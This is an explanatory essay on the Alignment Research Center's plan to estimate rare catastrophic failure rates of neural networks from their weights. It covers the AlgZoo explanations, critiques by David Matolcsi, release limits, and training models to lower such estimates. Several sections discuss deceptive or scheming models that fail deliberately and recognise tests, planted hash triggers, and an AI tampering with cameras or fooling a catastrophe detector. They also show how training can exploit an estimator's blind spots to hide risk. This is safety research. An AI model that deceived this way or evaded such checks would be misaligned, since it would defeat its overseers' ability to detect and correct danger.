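This is very close to the measured rate, and it was calculated from the trained network's weights. Measuring the rate of this uncommon failure to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs, while the calculation takes only a few operations.

Surprise accounting assigns the explanation about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four regions that are clearly right, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about as much optimisation to select these weights, so it regards the network as fully understood.

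Checking every region would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between the weights. It also used what it learned to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC has worked out what five of them do. Two track the largest number so far. One stores the maximum of zero and all the numbers before the latest, and the other stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Their sum is the new maximum, which the first neuron stores at the next step. The other three neurons each store a maximum minus the latest number, and two of these maxima each leave out one number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.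 ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate but needs 22 neurons.

Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC has not worked out. ARC also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the first five, so it cannot estimate the network's accuracy well. Sampling a thousand runs of the network would measure its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, using roughly three million multiplications. ARC has issued a public challenge to match sampling on this network and says success would be a major research breakthrough. To prevent a lucky guess from winning, it proposes adding random noise to the weights and averaging the error over many noisy copies.

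### Facts that come from the data

AlgZoo avoids a difficulty that David Matolcsi considers the biggest obstacle to finding explanations. ARC has publicised his critical posts on its blog, and some of its researchers have replied to them.

GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about American history that no analysis of the weights could derive. An explanation therefore has to accept some facts as regularities in the data. Matolcsi asks which facts it should be allowed to accept this way. If "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" also counts as a regularity, the explanation is useless against a deceptive model.

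In 2026, ARC proposed that an estimator may learn facts about the data from samples but must explain everything the network computes from them, including the effect of losing a queen in chess. The estimator should prefer simple facts, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which a few weights can store. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an estimator looking for simple facts should break it down further.

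This settles the question in principle for purely computational tasks like those in AlgZoo, but it is still a plan for language models. One ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the issue, but came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. ARC intends to test its answer once it can explain networks trained on computational tasks.

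### Deciding what deserves an explanation

Matolcsi also worries that a search for explanations would waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewards such explanations could use up its budget on physics the model never learned, before it reached anything related to deception. ARC once hoped to find what matters by working backwards from a catastrophe detector, but according to Matolcsi it had no plan for doing so.

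A commenter pointed out that gradient descent faces the same problem and solves it without anyone specifying which facts to memorise and which to derive. A search for explanations that closely followed gradient descent might make the same choices, and so treat deception as something the model derives rather than as a basic fact. Matolcsi was not convinced, because gradient descent only has to find a model that performs well, and that model may be a scheming one. A search for explanations has to uncover the scheming reliably, even though doing so doesn't help to explain good performance.

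In 2026, ARC replied that it no longer needs to rank facts by importance. It now imagines an estimator that can run for as long as the budget allows, and a single explanation of everything the network has learned. A network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of about a trillion parameters, which would be enough to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice. The explanation would leave out details without structure, and the estimator would calculate them as it ran.

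This removes the ranking problem only if such a complete explanation exists and is computationally feasible. For real data, somebody must still decide which facts about the world to model. ARC would learn whatever is needed to predict the network's training loss, since the network learned its own facts by reducing that loss. Matolcsi, who no longer followed the work closely, did not respond in detail.

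### Tools, people and other AI systems

A model that uses a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works, and a model that searches the web depends on what other people have written. ARC agrees that an explanation of such a model's success has to include facts about its environment, for example that a calculator gives correct answers. It would represent these facts using the flexible methods of machine learning, trained to predict what happens. ARC feels fairly good about this idea but has not worked on it much.

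Explaining outcomes that other agents bring about raises a different problem. We expect to find food in a shop because competent people have the job of putting it there, even if we don't know how they do it. Matolcsi accepts that explanations will need such shortcuts, but he sees a danger in them because "a capable AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

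ARC concedes part of this in its reply. If a model builds another AI to do its work, ARC does not promise that the new AI will be aligned, and it expects the model to be uncertain about this too. ARC hopes to give AIs that do research the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers. This narrows the problem ARC claims to solve, but leaves open how much an explanation may rely on an agent's goals.

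### Starting at the beginning of training

An explanation that grows with the network has to start during pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text, before developers give it a particular task. Matolcsi found it daunting to explain all of a model's abilities at that stage, in a form that could later account for any specific behaviour. ARC's newer plan requires this, since the explanation is meant to cover the whole model.

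He also points out that a company may refuse to train a new model from scratch. If it only wants to refine a base model that it trained years ago, nobody will have watched the structure form. As Matolcsi understood it, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to retrain. ARC's replies to him don't solve this problem.

### Whether a search will find explanations

In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable.

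He considers the first bet very likely to succeed. Matolcsi is more doubtful and offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. It states that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of $1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC could not find a simple reason for it to be true. ARC is therefore committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found.

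The second bet is riskier. Mathematicians working by hand have found many surprising patterns and have usually managed to explain them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can also find their explanations with similar effort. *Returning to ARC* puts the odds of this below 50%.

In the posts he wrote after leaving ARC, Matolcsi describes what would change his mind. He would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and less impressed by one that worked for a single task. ARC's published analyses in AlgZoo cover one task, rely heavily on human insight, and succeed only on networks with up to 32 parameters.

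A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* wanted ARC to aim lower, by improving and testing the assumptions people already make when they analyse a model statistically. ARC called this probably the best critique it had read and admitted that its reply did not fully rebut the central concern. Matolcsi puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at practically zero, and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. *Returning to ARC* estimates about 10%, and adds that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

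## Using the estimate in validation and in training

If the search for explanations succeeds, a developer can estimate a trained model's failure probability. The developer can use the estimate to decide whether to release the model, or can train the model further to lower the estimate. The estimator must meet a higher standard for training, because the weights then change in response to its errors.

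### Deciding whether to release a model

A developer can set a limit in advance and hold back any model whose estimated failure probability exceeds it. Angell and colleagues hope that their sampling-based estimates can guide deployment decisions this way. A developer can check the estimate by running the model when the failure rate is one in a thousand, but for the much rarer failures that concern ARC, the estimate may be wrong by several powers of ten.

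The Alignment Research Center argues in its tail-risk post that such an estimate would still be useful, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause harm should fail far more often than one that could do so only by accident. The developer then needs only to detect that the model would cause harm deliberately under some conditions, and doesn't need to know how often a benign model fails by accident.

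We can work out how large an error this argument allows. Let $d$ be the failure rate of the deceptive model and $b$ that of the benign one, and suppose that each estimate may be off by up to $k$ powers of ten in either direction. Some limit separates the two models if

$$10^{-k}d > 10^{k}b, \quad\text{or}\quad k < \tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{d}{b}.$$

With the earlier rates of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-30}$, a limit of $10^{-21}$ works as long as both errors stay below nine powers of ten. If the deceptive model were better at recognising tests and failed only at a rate of $10^{-24}$, the limit would have to move to $10^{-27}$ and both errors would have to stay below three powers of ten.

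Errors of this size are plausible. When Parulekar and Liu ran tests on small language models, the spread of the errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten across methods, even though the events were far more common than those considered here. Both failure rates in the calculation are also invented. A developer would have to choose the limit without knowing how often a deceptive model slips up, and false alarms from the catastrophe detector could hide the difference between the two rates.

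The direction of the error also matters, because overestimating the probability of failure can lead a developer to reject a usable model, and underestimating it can lead to the release of a dangerous one. QLD, which recombines activations from different runs, mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu note that language models' activations have heavy tails dominated by a few outliers, and that this structure can remain after whitening. A release rule based on QLD might therefore reject many safe models.

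### Errors that hide the difference

The error allowance of nine powers of ten gives less protection than it appears to, because an estimator may make its largest errors on the models it is supposed to detect.

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the benign and deceptive models each take any given step by accident on one input in a million. If the accidents are independent, the benign model fails at a rate of $10^{-30}$. The deceptive model also takes all five steps deliberately on one input in $10^{12}$. As with the common causes discussed earlier, this barely changes the rate of any single step, so an estimator that multiplies the five rates gives about $10^{-30}$ for both models. It therefore underestimates the deceptive model's failure rate by a factor of about $10^{18}$.

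ARC's argument therefore holds even if the estimate of how often the model decides to cause harm is poor, but not if the estimator misses the decision altogether. If the estimator detects the decision in the weights, the model will be over the limit whether the estimated rate is $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-15}$.

A low estimate is thus only as reassuring as the estimator is reliable. Suppose the estimate is $10^{-18}$, but there is a 1% chance that it misses a common cause that makes the true rate $10^{-9}$. The expected failure rate is then about

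$$0.01 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-11},$$

which is ten million times the estimate. Lowering the estimate to $10^{-30}$ would not change this figure.

### Checking estimates below the reach of sampling

To learn how often an estimator misses a common cause, we have to compare its estimates with true failure rates. Wu and Hilton measured those rates using $2^{32}$ runs of each model, and Wu and colleagues used $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion. In 17 billion runs, an event with probability $10^{-8}$ occurs about 170 times on average, and one with probability $10^{-10}$ fewer than twice. Nobody has directly checked estimates of probabilities below roughly $10^{-10}$, even for these very small networks.

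Large models reach the limit much sooner. Suppose a model uses a trillion weights for each token and writes thousand-token answers. At two operations per weight for each token, generating $2^{34}$ answers takes about $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the same compute would train the model on almost six trillion tokens.

Sampling can still expose some bad estimates. If the estimate is $10^{-15}$ and a failure occurs within ten billion runs, the estimate is almost certainly far too low. But if no failure occurs, we learn only that the true rate is probably below $3 \times 10^{-10}$. A deceptive model that fails at a rate of $10^{-12}$ would usually pass this check.

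A developer could instead test the estimator on more common events and assume that it is equally accurate on rare ones, but this assumption can be wrong. For the gamma distribution used earlier, the estimate based on the third cumulant was close for the most common event but 14 times too low for the rarest.

The remaining option is to build models whose failure rates are known by construction, for example by planting triggers based on a hash function. If an estimator found the trigger in all of 300 such models, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1%. The last calculation assumed this figure, which would apply only to triggers like the planted ones. Deception that develops during training may look quite different in the weights.

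### Lowering the estimate by gradient descent

A release test uses the estimate without changing the model. Wu and Hilton point out that if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, developers can also train the model to lower it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce a loss.

A single neuron shows how this works. Suppose the model fails when the neuron's value exceeds a threshold $t$. The neuron adds up the previous layer's activations using the weights $w$, and those activations have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. If we treat the neuron's value as Gaussian, it has mean $\mu = w\cdot m$ and variance $\sigma^2 = w^{\mathsf T}Sw$, and the estimated failure probability is

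$$\hat p = 1-\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w\,\hat p = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma}\left(m + \frac{z}{\sigma}\,Sw\right).$$

When the threshold is above the mean, a small step against this gradient increases the number of standard deviations between them. The earlier layers' weights affect $m$ and $S$ through the formulas for propagating means and covariances, so the chain rule gives a gradient for those weights as well.

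With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $t = 6$, the estimate is about $10^{-9}$. Lowering the mean by 0.1 almost halves it, and reducing the standard deviation by 5% divides it by about seven. Ordinary training on batches of 10,000 random inputs would encounter a failure in only one batch in 100,000, but the estimate provides a gradient at every step, even when no input fails.

In practice, a developer would add the estimate to the ordinary loss as a penalty, so that the model stays useful. The logarithm of the estimate would probably work better than the estimate itself, because the estimate's gradient in this example is only about $6 \times 10^{-9}$.

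Wu and colleagues expect models trained this way to generalise very differently. If a dangerous event never occurs during ordinary training, the model may not learn to avoid it. Training on a good estimate could teach the model to avoid the event even though nobody has seen it happen, which would matter if a later distribution shift made the event more common.

### Training on failures that somebody has found

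We can also lower an importance sampling estimate by gradient descent, but this only trains the model on failures that the search has found. Suppose the model chooses its outputs at random and fails on input $x$ with probability $q_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If we draw $N$ inputs from the search distribution $G$, the gradient of the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D(x_i)}{G(x_i)}\,\nabla_\theta\,q_\theta(x_i).$$

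Each term comes from one input, so failures on inputs that the search never produces contribute nothing to the gradient. Wu and Hilton therefore regard this as essentially adversarial training. The main difference is the weight $D/G$, which is larger for inputs that are common under $D$.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for rare outputs in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They start from a weakness of reinforcement learning, which samples a model's answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. As bad answers become rarer, training samples them less often and so does less to suppress them directly. If a bad answer has probability $10^{-6}$ and each step samples 500 answers, it appears about once every 2,000 steps.

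Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad answers that the main model might still give, then directly lowers the probability of those answers. In one test, the small language model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With completions this short, they could calculate the exact probability that a completion contains a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average score. They gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model.

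This is good evidence that training can keep reducing a failure after ordinary sampling has almost stopped finding it. But RePULSe directly penalises only the kinds of bad answer that its second model finds, although Zhao and colleagues train that model to cover as many kinds as possible.

### Training on failures that nobody has found

Activation extrapolation could avoid this limit. QLD may count a recombined pair of activations as a failure even if every sampled run was harmless, and training the model to lower the estimate would penalise such pairs. The published version counts these pairs, and a count gives no useful gradient, so a developer would first need a smoother version. Cumulant propagation is already differentiable and runs no inputs through the network.

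The Alignment Research Center imagines using such an estimator to train the model against a changing distribution of inputs:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_D\,\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M_\theta(x))=1].$$

The procedure adjusts $D$ to make failures more likely and adjusts the model to make them less likely. If $D$ had to put all its weight on a single input, this would be ordinary adversarial training. With a Gaussian $D$, the procedure can instead search for a mean and covariance that give a high estimated failure probability, then train the model on that whole distribution.

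The model could satisfy this objective by fooling the catastrophe detector. ARC therefore proposes replacing $C$ in the objective with $\max\{C(M(x)), A(x)\}$, where $A$ is an anomaly detector that returns 1 if the output looks harmless for an unusual reason. The maximum is 0 only if neither detector flags the output.

The Alignment Research Center applies the same idea to the vault with the diamond. Developers have no examples of the most sophisticated tampering with the cameras, so they cannot train the vault's AI to prevent it. But even a very skilled robber might be caught once in a trillion attempts. Training the AI to reduce the estimated rate of detectable tampering might therefore also protect against tampering that usually goes undetected, but only if the same defences stop both.

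### Relaxed and latent adversarial training

ARC describes its estimates as instances of relaxed adversarial training, a general proposal to replace the search for a catastrophic input with an easier problem. For example, it may be infeasible to find an input with a particular hash, but easy to describe what the network would do given such an input. A developer could then penalise the network for that behaviour. The proposal doesn't specify how to describe such cases, and estimating the probability of failure is one way to do so.

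Latent adversarial training instead searches for small changes to a network's internal activations that make the network misbehave, and trains it to behave well despite them. According to Wu and Hilton, it can therefore work even when inputs that cause failure are hard to find, like activation extrapolation. Suppose a network computes the hash, stores the result of the comparison in one neuron, and fails if that neuron is on. Latent adversarial training could switch the neuron on directly and train away the harmful response without needing a matching input.

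However, this procedure does not estimate how likely the changed activations are. A small change may produce activations that occur on one input in a million or on none at all, and the training treats both cases alike, so much of it could go toward impossible situations. An estimator weights each situation by its probability, which focuses the training better but makes it depend on the estimator's assumptions. In validation, the search also gives no estimate of the failure rate, even if the network resists every change it tries.

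### Experiments with training on estimates

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, which they call mechanistic distillation. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Their teacher had random weights and a width of 16, and their student had a width of 8. Both had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs.

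To estimate this loss without samples, Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice. They used cumulant propagation with $K=2$ to estimate the means and covariances of all the outputs, and combined them using

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

where $A$ is an output of the teacher and $B$ the matching output of the student. They compared this with ordinary gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much compute per step. Each method had 256 steps and its own tuned learning rate.

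Mechanistic distillation worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. A student that learned only the means of the teacher's outputs would have a loss of 0.23, the outputs' average variance. Both methods reached a lower loss.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small disadvantage. The first is that cumulant propagation has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. The second is that the error of a random batch changes from step to step and partly cancels out, while a mechanistic estimate can keep erring in the same direction. Over 256 steps, identical errors add up to 256 times a single error, compared with typically 16 times for independent errors of the same size.

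Earlier, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, trained small networks on means and covariances instead of individual examples. If a network's loss is the squared error, its average depends only on the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the outputs for each class $t$:

$$\sum_t p(t)\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t + \lVert\mu_t-t\rVert^2\right).$$

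Here $p(t)$ is the share of inputs in class $t$, and the target output is the class label $t$ itself. Fischer and colleagues calculated the output means and covariances layer by layer from those of the inputs, and trained the weights to reduce this loss.

Their simplest task had four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. They trained networks with ten hidden neurons, using the mean and covariance of each cluster in one version and of each class in the other. Both versions reached at least 91% accuracy, where the best possible was 97.5%. When they switched from class statistics to cluster statistics halfway through training, the weights began changing about as fast as they had at the start, so the two sets of statistics had evidently led to very different networks.

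According to Wu and colleagues, the same study also trained small networks this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Fischer and colleagues found that means and covariances largely account for how well networks classify these digits, but they constructed another data set whose classes differ only in third- and higher-order correlations. A method that tracks only means and covariances cannot learn to separate such classes, and for the same reason it could not penalise a failure that depends on those correlations.

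Both studies trained networks to do well on average. No published experiment appears to have reduced a rare failure in a trained model by lowering an estimate that does not rely on finding failures, so the main argument for this kind of training is still untested.

### Optimising against the estimator

Gradient descent may lower the estimate by removing the failure, or by finding weights for which the estimator's assumptions are wrong. In the second case, the risk does not fall.

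This can happen even if the estimator starts out accurate. Suppose a model fails when a neuron's value exceeds 6. The value usually follows a standard normal distribution, but on one input in a billion a hidden trigger sets it to 10. The true failure rate is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, half from the Gaussian variation and half from the trigger. The trigger barely affects the mean and variance, so a Gaussian estimate gives about $10^{-9}$, only a factor of two too low.

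Suppose training halves the neuron's normal standard deviation but doesn't change the trigger. The threshold is then 12 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate falls to about $2 \times 10^{-33}$. The true failure rate only halves, to $10^{-9}$, so the estimate is now too low by a factor of more than $10^{23}$, compared with a factor of two before.

In this example, training does nothing about the part of the risk that the estimator misses, but it could also move risk into that part. If a failure depended on many comparisons like the one in Thomas Read's network, which always succeeds, each would halve a layer-by-layer estimate without making the failure any less likely. Gradient descent might rarely find such weights by chance. But if the harmful behaviour also improves the model's score on its main task, training rewards any weights that keep the behaviour while lowering its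 estimated probability.

Random sampling is less vulnerable to this, because each batch contains new inputs that the weights cannot have adapted to yet. An estimator with fixed assumptions has the same blind spots at every step. In the distillation experiment, Wu and colleagues could check the estimate by measuring the true loss with sampling, but this check would be infeasible for a failure rate of $10^{-12}$.

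Training on an estimate makes it less useful for validation, because a low value may then mean either that the model is safe or that training has exploited the estimator. A developer could keep a second estimator, with different assumptions, and use it only for the release decision. This would help if the two estimators missed different failures, but both might miss the same hidden cause.

### Updating the explanation during training

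ARC proposes updating the explanation throughout training. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a combination of a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part. The explanation would describe the structured part. If a training step creates a dependence that makes the estimate too low, the updated explanation should include that dependence and the estimate should rise again.

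This would remove the incentive to hide risk, provided that the explanation stays accurate as training changes the model. The matching sampling principle does not guarantee that, since an estimator can satisfy it and still return zero for sufficiently rare failures. Training could therefore drive the estimate to zero without removing the failure.

The "train and explain" version of the principle has another gap. It assumes that every training algorithm has a matching algorithm that builds the explanation. But if the model trains on the estimates, the explanation affects the weights through the estimates, and the weights determine what the next explanation has to describe. The developer therefore needs training and explaining algorithms that work together, and the conjecture does not directly imply that such a pair exists.

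The Alignment Research Center considers a doubling of training compute acceptable, but that covers only the search for the explanation. The estimator also has to run during training, and under the principle it can take as long as the sampling it has to match. If it has to match a million runs and an ordinary training step uses a thousand inputs, a single estimate could take about as long as a thousand steps. Calculating it every thousand steps would then add roughly as much compute as another training run, and the weights would change for a thousand steps between estimates.
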